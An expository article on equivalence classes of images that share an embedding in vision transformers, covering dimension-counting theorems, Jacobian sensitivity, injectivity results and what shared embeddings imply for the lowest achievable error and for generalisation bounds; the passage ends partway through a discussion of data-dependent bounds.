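# Embedding-space equivalence classes in vision transformers: which images a model treats as the same, and what follows for generalisation and robustness

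## Inputs, embeddings and equivalence classes

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. Other components, such as a classifier that assigns a label or a search system that looks up similar photographs, then work from the embedding instead of the image. If two images have exactly the same embedding, all of these components must treat them the same way, however different the images look to a person. The set of all images that share one embedding is an equivalence class.

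Any system that takes a model's embeddings as input must treat all images in an equivalence class the same way. What a classifier learns from one view of an object therefore carries over to every other view in the same class, but the classifier cannot separate a lizard from a church if both are in one class. Equivalence classes are a standard mathematical concept, and researchers had already looked for them in older kinds of image network before Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied them in ViTs in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*.

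### From pixels to embedding

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard way of feeding an image to a transformer, a type of network that until then had mostly processed text. The network cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap, writes each patch out as a vector, and multiplies each vector by the same learned matrix. This step is called the patch embedding. (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses "embedding" only for this step, while most of the work on equivalence classes uses it for the final vector.) The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch, which marks where the patch was in the image, and puts one extra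 vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts as a learned constant.

The sequence of vectors, or tokens, next passes through a stack of blocks. Each block begins with attention, which lets tokens exchange information. From every token the block computes a query, a key and a value, each by a learned matrix. The weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query i · key j) / √k,

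where k is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Token i then receives the weighted sum of all the values. A small two-layer network afterwards transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to what the token already held, so the number of tokens and their width stay constant from the first block to the last. For the "Huge" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with patches of 14 by 14 pixels and a final projection to 1,024 numbers, the sizes run as follows.

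| Stage | Shape | Numbers held |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| Patches, written out | 256 × 588 | 150,528 |
| Patch embeddings and class token | 257 × 1,280 | 328,960 |
| After each of the 32 blocks | 257 × 1,280 | 328,960 |
| Class token alone | 1 × 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Final embedding | 1 × 1,024 | 1,024 |

The middle of the network holds more than twice as many numbers as the image. The sharp reduction comes at the end, when the model discards 256 of its 257 vectors. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained encoder of this kind as the image part of a model that also handles sound and text, and scaled each embedding to the same length. This scaling adds equivalences, because vectors that differ only in length become identical. Later encoders use more numbers per vector. The largest DINOv3 model uses 4,096, according to *Unlocking Generalization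 in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), but that is still only one for every 37 values in a 224 by 224 image.

Not every ViT takes its embedding from the class token, and the suitable readout often depends on how the model was trained. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) uses the class token for a supervised encoder. For MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, it averages the patch vectors instead, because that task never optimises the class token directly. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) joins the class token to the average of the patch vectors, but uses attention pooling for SigLIP 2, which has no class token. Each readout is a different function of the image, so it has its own equivalence classes even when the transformer blocks are identical. Under average pooling, for instance, two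 images share an embedding whenever their patch vectors have the same mean.

Models that combine vision with language often use the patch vectors instead of a single vector for the whole image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a primer on such models, describes the usual arrangement, in which the class token can summarise the image for classification and the patch vectors go to the modules that mix image with text. The encoder in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) turns a 448 by 448 image into 1,024 vectors of width 1,536, or about 1.57 million numbers, compared with 602,112 in the input. The model merges these vectors four to one and passes the resulting 256 to its language model, or up to 4,096 for larger images. Two images are equivalent for such a model only if all their vectors match, so images with the same summary vector may not be equivalent. Most experiments on the equivalence classes of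 ViTs date from 2023 and 2024 and concern the single vector.

### When two images count as the same

The function f is the whole calculation from pixels to embedding. Two images x and y are equivalent when f(x) = f(y). Because this is an equality, every image is equivalent to itself, the order of x and y doesn't matter, and if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. Each image therefore belongs to exactly one equivalence class, possibly with no other members. If the classes of x and y shared an image z, then f(x) = f(z) = f(y), so x and y would be equivalent and their classes would be the same.

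Mathematicians also call such a class a fibre of f. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, describe a network as a chain of maps and use its classes to record which inputs it treats as the same. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, uses classes of representations rather than inputs, grouping representations that are equal up to rotation and scaling.

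A common way to look for equivalent images is to change one image step by step until its embedding approaches that of another. The search usually stops when the two embeddings are close but not equal. Such a pair is called a near-collision and satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ < ε for some tolerance ε. A claim that two images have "the same embedding" therefore means little without ε and the measure of closeness, which may be ordinary distance or cosine similarity (which compares directions and ignores length).

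Near-collisions also don't form equivalence classes, because they aren't transitive. For example, if three images have one-dimensional embeddings of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the tolerance is 1, the first nearly collides with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third are too far apart. A long enough chain of near-collisions can therefore connect images whose embeddings are very different.

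### Why classes merge with depth

The definition also applies when f is only the first part of the network. Let F(x) be the representation of image x after a given block, meaning all the token vectors at that point. The next block receives only F(x), so its output is g(F(x)) for some fixed function g. If F(x) = F(y), then g(F(x)) = g(F(y)), and the same holds for every later block, the readout and the head (the classifier or other component that takes the embedding as input). Later stages can therefore merge equivalence classes but cannot split them. This argument assumes that the network computes the same result on every run, as a ViT normally does after training.

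Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the corresponding sets for image classifiers. Images that agree at a given layer also agree in all their class scores, and images that agree in all their class scores get the same final label. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, apply the idea to the input of a ViT, where a pixel change that the patch embedding maps to zero has no effect on any later computation.

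Partway through the network, two images must match in all their token vectors to guarantee the same final embedding. The class token starts as the same learned constant for every image, but attention in the first block updates it from the patch vectors, so it then differs between images. In the design in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026), for example, the class token starts with no component that depends on the image's orientation and gains such components from the other tokens. A match between two class tokens at block 20 of 32 therefore does not guarantee that the final embeddings match. After the last block, only the class token goes forward, so a match in that vector is enough.

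### Sensitivity, worked by hand

A small linear example shows what a class looks like and how the output changes around it. Take images of three pixels with brightness a, b and c, and an embedding of two numbers:

f(a, b, c) = (a + b, 10c).

The image (5, 2, 1) has the embedding (7, 10). Its class contains every image (a, b, c) with a + b = 7 and 10c = 10. The third pixel must be 1, and the first two can be any numbers that sum to 7, so the class is the straight line of images (5 + t, 2 − t, 1) for every number t. If pixels can hold only non-negative whole numbers, as in most image files, the class has eight members, from (0, 7, 1) to (7, 0, 1).

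The line has direction (1, −1, 0), and the multiples of this vector make up the null space of f, the set of input changes that leave the embedding unchanged. Every equivalence class of a linear map is a shifted copy of its null space. The sensitive directions are perpendicular to the null space. Raising the third pixel by 0.1 moves the embedding from (7, 10) to (7, 11), ten times the length of the step. A step along (1, 1, 0) moves the embedding by √2, or about 1.41, times the step's length. The factors 10 and 1.41 are the singular values of the map, and any other direction perpendicular to the null space has a factor between them.

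A ViT is not linear, so researchers approximate it near a given image by a linear map. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives at that image: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the embedding changes with the j-th pixel value. For a small change Δ,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + JΔ.

In the three-pixel example, J has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 10) for every image. For the encoder that Salman and colleagues studied, J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, and its entries change from image to image.

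The null space of J contains the directions in which the embedding stays constant to first order, whereas in the linear case the embedding stays constant over any distance in those directions. For example, the equivalence classes of the function a² + b² are circles around the origin. At the point (1, 0), the null space points along (0, 1). A step of 0.1 in that direction changes the output from 1 to 1.01, because the straight step leaves the circle. Staying inside a curved class requires repeatedly adjusting the direction of movement.

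The Lipschitz constant summarises a map's sensitivity in one number. It is the smallest K for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ holds for all inputs u and v, as reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). For the three-pixel map, K is 10, the largest singular value. For a smooth nonlinear map on a convex region, such as the box of all permitted pixel values, K is the least upper bound of the Jacobian's largest singular value over that region. One can also compute the constant near a single image or along a single direction. In the three-pixel example, it is 10 along the third pixel and 0 along (1, −1, 0).

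Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. Pixel values are bounded, however, and self-attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, which is the setting of *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025).

A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent collisions. It limits how far apart two embeddings can be relative to the distance between their inputs, but it sets no minimum. Luo and colleagues give the example of matrices with a constant of 1 that still send a whole null space to zero. The Lipschitz constant of the head limits the effect of a near-collision, since a head with constant K turns embeddings less than ε apart into outputs less than Kε apart. This guarantee is weak if K is large. Even if K is small, a classifier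 may assign different labels to two nearby embeddings on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so only exactly equal embeddings are guaranteed to be treated the same by every head.

### Useful invariance and its failures

Whether a shared embedding is a fault depends on what the images show. Jacobsen and colleagues, who experimented on older networks rather than ViTs, judge this by the correct labels, which come from an oracle such as a human judge. A photograph of a cat shifted a few pixels to the left still shows a cat, so an encoder that gives both versions the same embedding has a useful invariance. If speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 share an embedding, no head can recover the limit, and the invariance is excessive. The opposite fault is over-sensitivity, where a change too faint to notice moves an image's embedding so far that the classifier gives the wrong label. Salman and colleagues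 show an example in which a classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "racing car".

The same invariance can be useful for one task and excessive for another. An encoder that ignores left-right reversal suits a cat classifier. Training often encourages this, since horizontal flips are among the standard alterations of training images that Liu and colleagues list. But a head that has to tell a left-turn sign from a right-turn sign would fail on such an encoder. When one encoder serves many heads, it is safer to keep apart any images that some head may need to distinguish, and to let the other heads learn to ignore the difference.

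The same image can also show both excessive invariance and over-sensitivity, depending on which image it is compared with. If someone imperceptibly alters a cat photograph until its embedding equals that of a racing car, comparing it with the original cat shows over-sensitivity, because the two pictures look the same but have distant embeddings. Comparing it with the racing car shows excessive invariance, because the pictures show different things but share an embedding. Jacobsen and colleagues make this argument for classifiers.

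## What mathematics says about which inputs must share an embedding

### Counting dimensions

If pixel values can vary continuously, an encoder that turns 150,528 of them into 1,024 numbers must give some different images exactly the same embedding. The proof requires only that the encoder is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the image makes only a small change to the embedding, so no training method can prevent this.

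The idea is easiest to see when images have two pixels, making each image a point on a plane, and the model outputs one number. For each point on any circle in this plane, we can subtract the output at the opposite point from the output at the point itself. Moving halfway around the circle swaps the two points and reverses the sign of the difference. Because the difference changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, where two opposite images have the same output.

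The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to higher dimensions. A continuous map from an n-dimensional sphere to n numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. The encoder's embedding has 1,024 numbers, and any 1,025 independent directions of change define a 1,024-dimensional sphere around an image. Some pair of opposite images on that sphere therefore has identical embeddings. This holds however small the sphere is, so close to every image there are pairs of images that share an exact embedding and that nobody could tell apart.

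The theorem also gives collisions between images that are further apart. A mosaic made of a 32 by 32 grid of flat-coloured squares has 3,072 free colour values. The theorem applies to the surface of the box of permitted values as well as to a sphere, and opposite points on that surface are photographic negatives of each other. So for every continuous encoder with 1,024 outputs, some mosaic with at least one colour value at its limit shares its embedding with its own negative. The rest of the mosaic may be close to mid-grey, however, so this doesn't guarantee a collision between two meaningful pictures.

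By the implicit function theorem, a class is a smooth surface near any image where the embedding's Jacobian has its full rank of 1,024. The surface has 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions, or 99.3% of the dimensions of the input space. If the model scales every embedding to the same length, as ImageBind does, the rank is at most 1,023, and the surface has 149,505 dimensions where the rank is 1,023.

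Where the rank drops further, the null space grows but the class may not. At the origin, both derivatives of a² + b² are zero, so the null space is the whole plane, but the class is a single point. The null space of a² − b² at the origin is also the whole plane, but the class is a pair of crossing lines. The dimension of the null space at an image therefore does not always equal the dimension of its class.

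### How large the classes must be

The local dimension of a class doesn't show how far it extends. Klartag (2016) proved in *Convex geometry and waist inequalities* that any continuous map from the n-dimensional unit cube to ℓ numbers has a fibre whose (n − ℓ)-dimensional volume is at least 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, some class is therefore at least as large as the set of images that agree on 1,024 chosen pixel values and vary freely in the rest. An encoder that copied 1,024 pixel values would have classes of exactly this size, so no stronger bound can hold for every encoder.

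Klartag also proves an earlier inequality by the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, which applies to images of random noise. Suppose each pixel value comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any continuous map from images to ℓ numbers, there is one output whose class lies within distance r of at least a share p of these images, where p is the probability that a vector of ℓ such random values has length r or less.

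For ℓ = 1,024, this probability exceeds 99% at r = 34, while a typical noise image has length 388. So for every continuous encoder with ℓ = 1,024, there is one embedding that more than 99% of noise images could be given exactly by changing their pixel values, typically by less than 9% of the noise's standard deviation. The same class satisfies the inequality at every distance r, whereas in the newer inequality of *Waist inequality and a Hurewicz-type theorem for mean dimension* (2026) the large class may depend on r.

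This closeness follows from the dimensions alone, whatever the model's weights. But the result is about noise and may not hold for photographs. Gromov's inequality also doesn't determine which embedding is involved or guarantee that the altered pixels stay within their permitted range.

### Counting bits

Computers store pixels as whole numbers and embeddings with limited precision, so there are finitely many of each. An image of 150,528 8-bit values takes 1,204,224 bits, and an embedding of 1,024 32-bit numbers takes 32,768. There are 2^1,204,224 possible images and at most 2^32,768 possible embeddings, so exact collisions must exist on a real computer too. The average class holds at least 2^1,171,456 images.

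Many of these collisions are harmless. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value in one photograph produces 2^150,528 versions that look the same. There are only 2^32,768 possible embeddings, so many of the versions must collide. But that is still easily enough to give every photograph ever taken its own embedding, so we can't tell from the bit count alone whether a lizard ever shares an embedding with a church.

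The counting argument also does not imply any collisions in the middle of the network. After each block, the "Huge" model holds 328,960 numbers, or 10.5 million bits at 32-bit precision, which is more than the image contains. The same applies to a vision-language model whose patch vectors together hold more numbers than the image. These models may still map different images to the same vectors, depending on their weights.

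In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) use a related count for language models. They assume a transformer cannot distinguish inputs that are too close together, and then show that at most (1 + 2r/ε)^d vectors more than ε apart fit into a ball of radius r in d dimensions. From this bound they derive a limit on the number of different texts that prompts of a given length can produce.

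The same bound applies to near-collisions between images. For embeddings of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, any collection of more than 2,001^1,024 images (about 2^11,230) must contain two whose embeddings differ by no more than the tolerance. At this tolerance, the embedding can distinguish far fewer images than its 32,768 bits would allow.

### Why language models can separate every prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a seemingly opposite result for language transformers. With probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word.

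The proof fixes two different prompts, s and s′, and lets the weights θ vary. With r for the last-token vector, it defines

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them near every point. So h is real-analytic as well, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume.

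To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at the last position, the network can pass that token's vector through unchanged. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the last position. Two given prompts therefore collide with probability zero. Because the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

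The probability of a collision is still zero after any fixed number of training steps. Outside a set of measure zero, a gradient step is a locally reversible change of the weights, so it can't map a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume.

A small example shows how this fits with the two counts. Take images of two pixels with brightness a and b, and the single output

f(a, b) = a + √2·b.

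Suppose a function maps a two-pixel image with brightnesses a and b to the number a + b√2. If a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the output is computed exactly, all 65,536 images have different outputs, because √2 is irrational. If brightness can be any real number, (√2, 0) and (0, 1) both give √2. If a computer rounds the output to two decimals, some of the 65,536 whole-number images must share an output, because only 61,563 values are available between 0 and 615.62.

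von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also stresses that the finite set of prompts is crucial, and extends the result to every layer. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or the weights without collisions form an open and dense set, so that weights without collisions exist arbitrarily close to any others. The guarantee for training leaves out weight clipping and low-precision updates.

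The result may extend to images, but this is an inference, and Nikolaou and colleagues list vision transformers as an open problem. The set of 8-bit images is finite, and a standard ViT consists of real-analytic parts. Suitable weights also seem able to separate any two images, because the patch embedding could preserve a pixel that differs and attention could copy it to the class token. If so, almost every ViT would give different 8-bit images different embeddings in exact arithmetic.

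That separation would have little practical value. By the bound that Meyer and colleagues use, among 2^1,204,224 different embeddings of length 1, at least two must be within about 10^−354 of each other, which is far less than the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point format, about 10^−45.

Tests on real text found much larger gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none closer than their threshold of 10^−6. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. Von Strauss found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit internal values, but found a modest number with 4-bit values, mostly in deeper layers. These tests sampled ordinary prompts, whereas someone searching for image collisions can adjust each pixel almost continuously.

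von Strauss also estimates a lower counterpart of the Lipschitz constant: the smallest change in representation per token that differs between two prompts. For a ViT with continuous pixel values, the corresponding constant is exactly zero, since different images with equal embeddings exist near every image.

Dimension counting doesn't rule out separating all images when the output includes every token vector. The "Huge" ViT, for example, has enough numbers before the readout to represent every image differently in principle, even if images are treated as continuous. Nikolaou and colleagues credit *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) with a separation result of this kind for randomly initialised transformers.

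### Whether every embedding has an image

A map is surjective if every possible output has at least one input. For an encoder, this would mean that every possible embedding comes from some image. Surjectivity is independent of whether inputs collide. For example, the map (a, b) → a reaches every number and also sends all pairs with the same a to the same output.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked which parts of a network have this property for almost all weights. Softmax attention alone does not, and neither do two-layer networks with the activation functions ReLU or GELU. A simplified form of attention without the softmax does. So does any continuous component f inside the usual "pre-norm" arrangement,

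g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and size.

A pre-norm block, which maps x to x + f(LN(x)), can produce any output y. Layer normalisation produces only vectors of limited length, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some M. The block outputs y when x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves some point unchanged, which is the required x. The argument also works for sequences of tokens, and a stack of surjective blocks is surjective.

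Standard ViTs use pre-norm blocks, so their stack can output any array of token vectors if it can take any array as input. But images produce only some of those input arrays. In the "Huge" model, an image has 150,528 dimensions and an array of token vectors has 328,960. A smooth map can't fill the larger space from the smaller one, so almost none of the arrays that the last block could output come from an image.

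Reading out only 1,024 numbers removes this obstacle, but the theorem still assumes that the token vectors entering the stack can take any value. Pixels also have a fixed range, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded box has bounded outputs, so a ViT can't produce every vector of 1,024 numbers. A final layer normalisation or scaling to unit length restricts the outputs too. Jiang and Haghtalab show that layer normalisation placed after the residual sum confines the output to a bounded set.

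For embeddings of unit length, the theorem doesn't establish whether permitted images reach every direction, because the input in the fixed-point proof may be far outside the pixel range. But if the Jacobian at an image has the largest rank the readout allows, nearby images reach every permitted embedding within some small distance of that image's embedding. The theorem behind this local result gives no general value for that distance.

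### Distances measured by the output

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, describe how equivalence classes fit together inside the input space. They measure a small change of input by how far it moves the output. For a change Δ at the input x, this distance is

‖JΔ‖ = √(Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ).

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it carries the distance measure on the output space back to the input space. Under this metric, the length of a path through the input space equals the length of the path that the output traces. Benfenati and colleagues apply this construction to the map from patch embeddings to the model's predictions, but it also works for the map from pixels to an embedding.

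In the earlier example, f(a, b) = a² + b², a circle centred on the origin has length zero because the output never changes along it. The straight line from (1, 0) to (2, 0) has length 3 because the output rises from 1 to 4. Curves of length zero connect inputs that the network maps to the same output, and Benfenati and colleagues use these curves to define their equivalence classes. Under their assumptions, each class is a connected smooth surface, and the classes fill the input space without crossing.

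Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, consider a classifier with ten outputs for 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. They give the dimension of each equivalence class as 784 − 10 = 774. If the outputs are probabilities that sum to one, only nine can vary independently, so the dimension is 775.

The theory assumes that every layer is smooth, has a Jacobian of full rank everywhere, and maps its input space onto the whole of the next space. A ViT with GELU activations meets the smoothness condition. Each layer meets the onto condition if the next space is defined to contain only the arrays that layer can produce, but not if it contains all possible token arrays. Benfenati and Marta note that the dimension of these spaces need not equal the number of units in a layer. The supplement by Benfenati and colleagues also allows layers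 that increase the dimension, such as the patch embedding of the "Huge" model, if they map different inputs to different outputs.

Full rank is the hardest condition to establish. A generic smooth map from 150,528 dimensions to 1,024 can lose rank on a set of dimension 1,023. That set is a tiny part of the input space, but the theory requires it to be empty. Salman and colleagues computed the Jacobian's singular values for individual images and found a few dominant directions, but checking individual images can't establish full rank everywhere. Numerical error also makes it hard to tell a very small singular value from zero.

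Benfenati and colleagues define a layer as a fixed matrix followed by a smooth reversible function, whereas attention computes its mixing weights from the input. They argue that transformers fit the theory because their modules are smooth, but smoothness doesn't imply full rank. Benfenati and Marta extend the theory to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks and to ReLU. For scalar outputs, they also show that the surfaces still exist once one removes the points where all derivatives vanish. For trained ViTs, describing equivalence classes as smooth surfaces is therefore well founded near images where the rank is full, but nobody has proved it for the whole input space.

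### Whole classes and connected pieces

All the inputs that share an output need not be connected. Consider

f(a, b) = (a² − 1)·e^b.

The output is zero when a = 1 and when a = −1, so the inputs that give zero form two separate lines. Any path from one line to the other passes through inputs with a nonzero output. Benfenati and colleagues treat each connected piece as its own class, whereas a fibre, as usually defined, includes both lines.

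This function also exposes a gap in the theory. It is smooth, has full rank everywhere and takes every real value. Yet a path can leave the line a = −1, continue until the output is −ε, follow a curve on which the output stays at −ε, and then move to the line a = 1. This path has length 2ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so the distance between the lines is zero even though no path of constant output joins them.

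Benfenati and colleagues state that these two conditions are equivalent, but the equivalence requires an extra assumption. In the example, the connecting curves run further towards negative b as ε shrinks. They cannot do this if inputs are restricted to a closed, bounded box, such as the permitted pixel range, and two images at distance zero then lie in the same connected piece.

An algorithm that follows paths of constant output, such as SiMEC by Benfenati and colleagues, explores only one piece if it follows them exactly. A search that only has to end at a given embedding may reach another piece. Failing to connect two images by a path therefore doesn't show that their embeddings differ.

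Some theorems do describe connected pieces, but for simpler networks. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) shows that in narrow networks, every connected piece of a level set extends without limit. In the paper's example, a network with six hidden layers of two units each learned a boundary that continued past the edge of the plot, while a network with a single hidden layer of three units easily learned a closed one.

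Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a similar result for decision regions, the sets of inputs that receive the same label. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every region is unbounded. Their proof covers ReLU, as well as continuous activations that always rise or always fall. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) found that, for a certain class of activations, networks generally need layers wider than the input to learn regions made up of separate pieces. Narrower networks gave confident predictions along paths between regions that should have been separate.

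These results don't settle which inputs must share an embedding in a ViT, because the token vectors of the "Huge" model contain more numbers than its input, GELU falls before it rises, and the theorems don't cover attention. A decision region also contains many embeddings, so two images can lie in one connected region without being equivalent.

### Are the classes piecewise linear?

Salman and colleagues describe the classes of a ViT as piecewise linear, meaning they consist of flat pieces joined at edges. Their argument relies on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built only from linear maps and ReLUs is exactly linear in each region where the same units are active.

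Standard ViTs instead use GELU, a smooth function with no linear regions that multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable is below it. Attention and layer normalisation are also nonlinear, so even a ViT with ReLUs would generally have curved classes. Salman and colleagues call the linear model approximate because of the softmax.

A ViT with GELU is a real-analytic function, and a real-analytic function that is linear in any region with volume is the same linear function everywhere. Such a ViT therefore can't be piecewise linear unless it is linear throughout, which attention and normalisation rule out in practice. A class could still contain a flat piece, but the embedding would then have to stay constant however far that piece is extended. This happens in directions that the patch embedding ignores, but there is no general reason to expect it elsewhere.

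The proof that language models map different prompts to different representations relies on the same property, which ReLU lacks. Exactly flat pieces and that proof therefore require incompatible assumptions about the activation function.

Salman and colleagues measured the encoder's sensitivity to small steps along the directions given by the Jacobian, and the results closely matched the Jacobian's singular values. A linear map therefore describes the encoder well near the tested images, as one would expect of a smooth function, but the measurements don't establish that the classes stay flat over longer distances.

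On a curved class, a straight step along the null space changes the output by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the step's length. In the example of a² + b², a single step of 0.1 from (1, 0) raises the output by 0.01. Ten steps of 0.01, each along the null space at the current point, raise it by only 0.001 in total. Small steps can therefore follow a curved class closely, but a straight blend of two images from that class may have a different embedding from both.

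## Why shared embeddings limit generalisation and robustness

### The lowest error any head can reach

A head g makes its prediction g(f(x)) from the embedding alone, so merging images sets a minimum error for every head, however much data it learns from.

To find the minimum, take one equivalence class c. The head must give all its images the same label, and the best choice is the most common correct label in the class. The error within c is then 1 − max P(label | c). Weighting each class by its probability gives

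lowest error = Σ P(c) · (1 − max P(label | c)).

Suppose an encoder sorts animal photographs into three classes:

| Class | Share of all images | Cats | Dogs | Foxes | Lowest error in class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 8% |

The best head labels A "cat", B "dog" and C "fox", and gets 11% of images wrong. If every photograph clearly shows one animal, a classifier working from the pixels could label them all correctly, so merging accounts for the whole 11%. If some photographs are too blurred to label, even the best pixel classifier makes errors, and merging cannot reduce them.

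A large class does not in itself raise the minimum error. Merging A with another class of cats would add no error. Splitting C into dogs and foxes would cut the minimum from 11% to 3%. When embeddings vary continuously, a single class usually has probability zero, so the sum becomes an average over embeddings, E[1 − max P(label | f(x))].

### Near-collisions and deliberate changes

For a near-collision, a similar limit depends on the head's Lipschitz constant K. Suppose the head outputs the probability p that an image shows a cat. Image x shows a cat, image y shows a dog, and their embeddings are less than ε apart, so p(x) and p(y) differ by less than Kε. The head's errors on the two images are 1 − p(x) and p(y), and their average is more than

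(1 − Kε) / 2.

With K = 20 and ε = 0.001, the average error exceeds 0.49, compared with at least 0.5 for an exact collision.

A classifier that reports only the more likely label could still label both correctly, for example with p(x) = 0.505 and p(y) = 0.495. But its label must change somewhere on the line between the two embeddings. That line is shorter than ε, so at least one embedding is within ε/2 of a point where the label changes. Here, moving that embedding by about 0.0005 could change the label.

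Collisions do more harm when an attacker searches for them. If an attacker slightly alters a cat photograph until it has the same embedding as a photograph of a car, every head misclassifies at least one of the two. If a test set consists entirely of such pairs, no head can label more than half of it correctly under attack, however it is trained. The altered cat photographs may never occur in ordinary data, in which case they don't raise the lowest average error a head can achieve on that data.

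### What merging makes easier

The best encoder by the formula alone would keep every image separate. Merging images helps when training data is limited, because a label learned from one image then applies to its whole equivalence class.

*Common Variable Learning and Invariant Representation Learning using Siamese Neural Networks* (Shaham and Lederman, 2015) describes an ideal version of this. Three toys spin independently on separate tables. One camera sees a Yoda figure and a bulldog, while the other sees the bulldog and a bunny. Two networks learn to give equal outputs for pictures taken at the same moment and different outputs for mismatched pictures. The bulldog is the only toy both cameras see, so the ideal embedding depends only on its angle. All pictures with the same bulldog angle form one class, whatever the angle of the other toy.

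A head that predicts the bulldog's angle can then be trained without examples of how Yoda's position changes the picture, but the same embedding doesn't help to predict Yoda's angle.

### Generalisation bounds from partitions

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the idea of learning about whole groups of inputs into a bound on test error. They divide all possible pairs of image and label into K cells, without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, η)-robust if, whenever a training example and another possible example are in the same cell, the learned model's losses on the two differ by at most η. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples,

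|expected loss − training loss| ≤ η + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n),

where M is the largest possible loss. The first term, η, covers differences within cells. The second covers chance differences between the share of training examples in each cell and the cell's true probability. It grows with K because the training data must represent more cells.

For example, a head could label each equivalence class by majority vote of its training images. If each cell pairs one class with one label, the loss is constant within every cell and η is zero. With two labels, 10,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the bound on the difference between training and test error is 6 percentage points for 10 classes and 53 points for 1,000 classes. Fewer classes therefore make test error easier to predict from training error, but merging images with different labels raises the minimum error.

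For photographs, K is far too large. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images. With that many, the second term falls below 1, the largest possible error rate, only if K is less than about 924,000. Splitting only ten of an image's 150,528 pixel values into a dark half and a light half gives 1,024 cells per label, or 1,024,000 across ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

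Larger cells reduce K but can increase η. In Xu and Mannor's result for simple feed-forward neural networks, this trade-off gets worse with depth. If each unit's incoming weights have absolute values summing to at most α, and the activation function has Lipschitz constant β, then η is (αβ)^d times the cell diameter for d layers. With α = 2, β = 1 and 32 layers, the multiplier is about 4.3 billion, so the cells would have to be extremely small to keep η small.

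Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced most of the dependence on K with the number of cells that contain training examples, T. For a loss of at most 1, their second term is

(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

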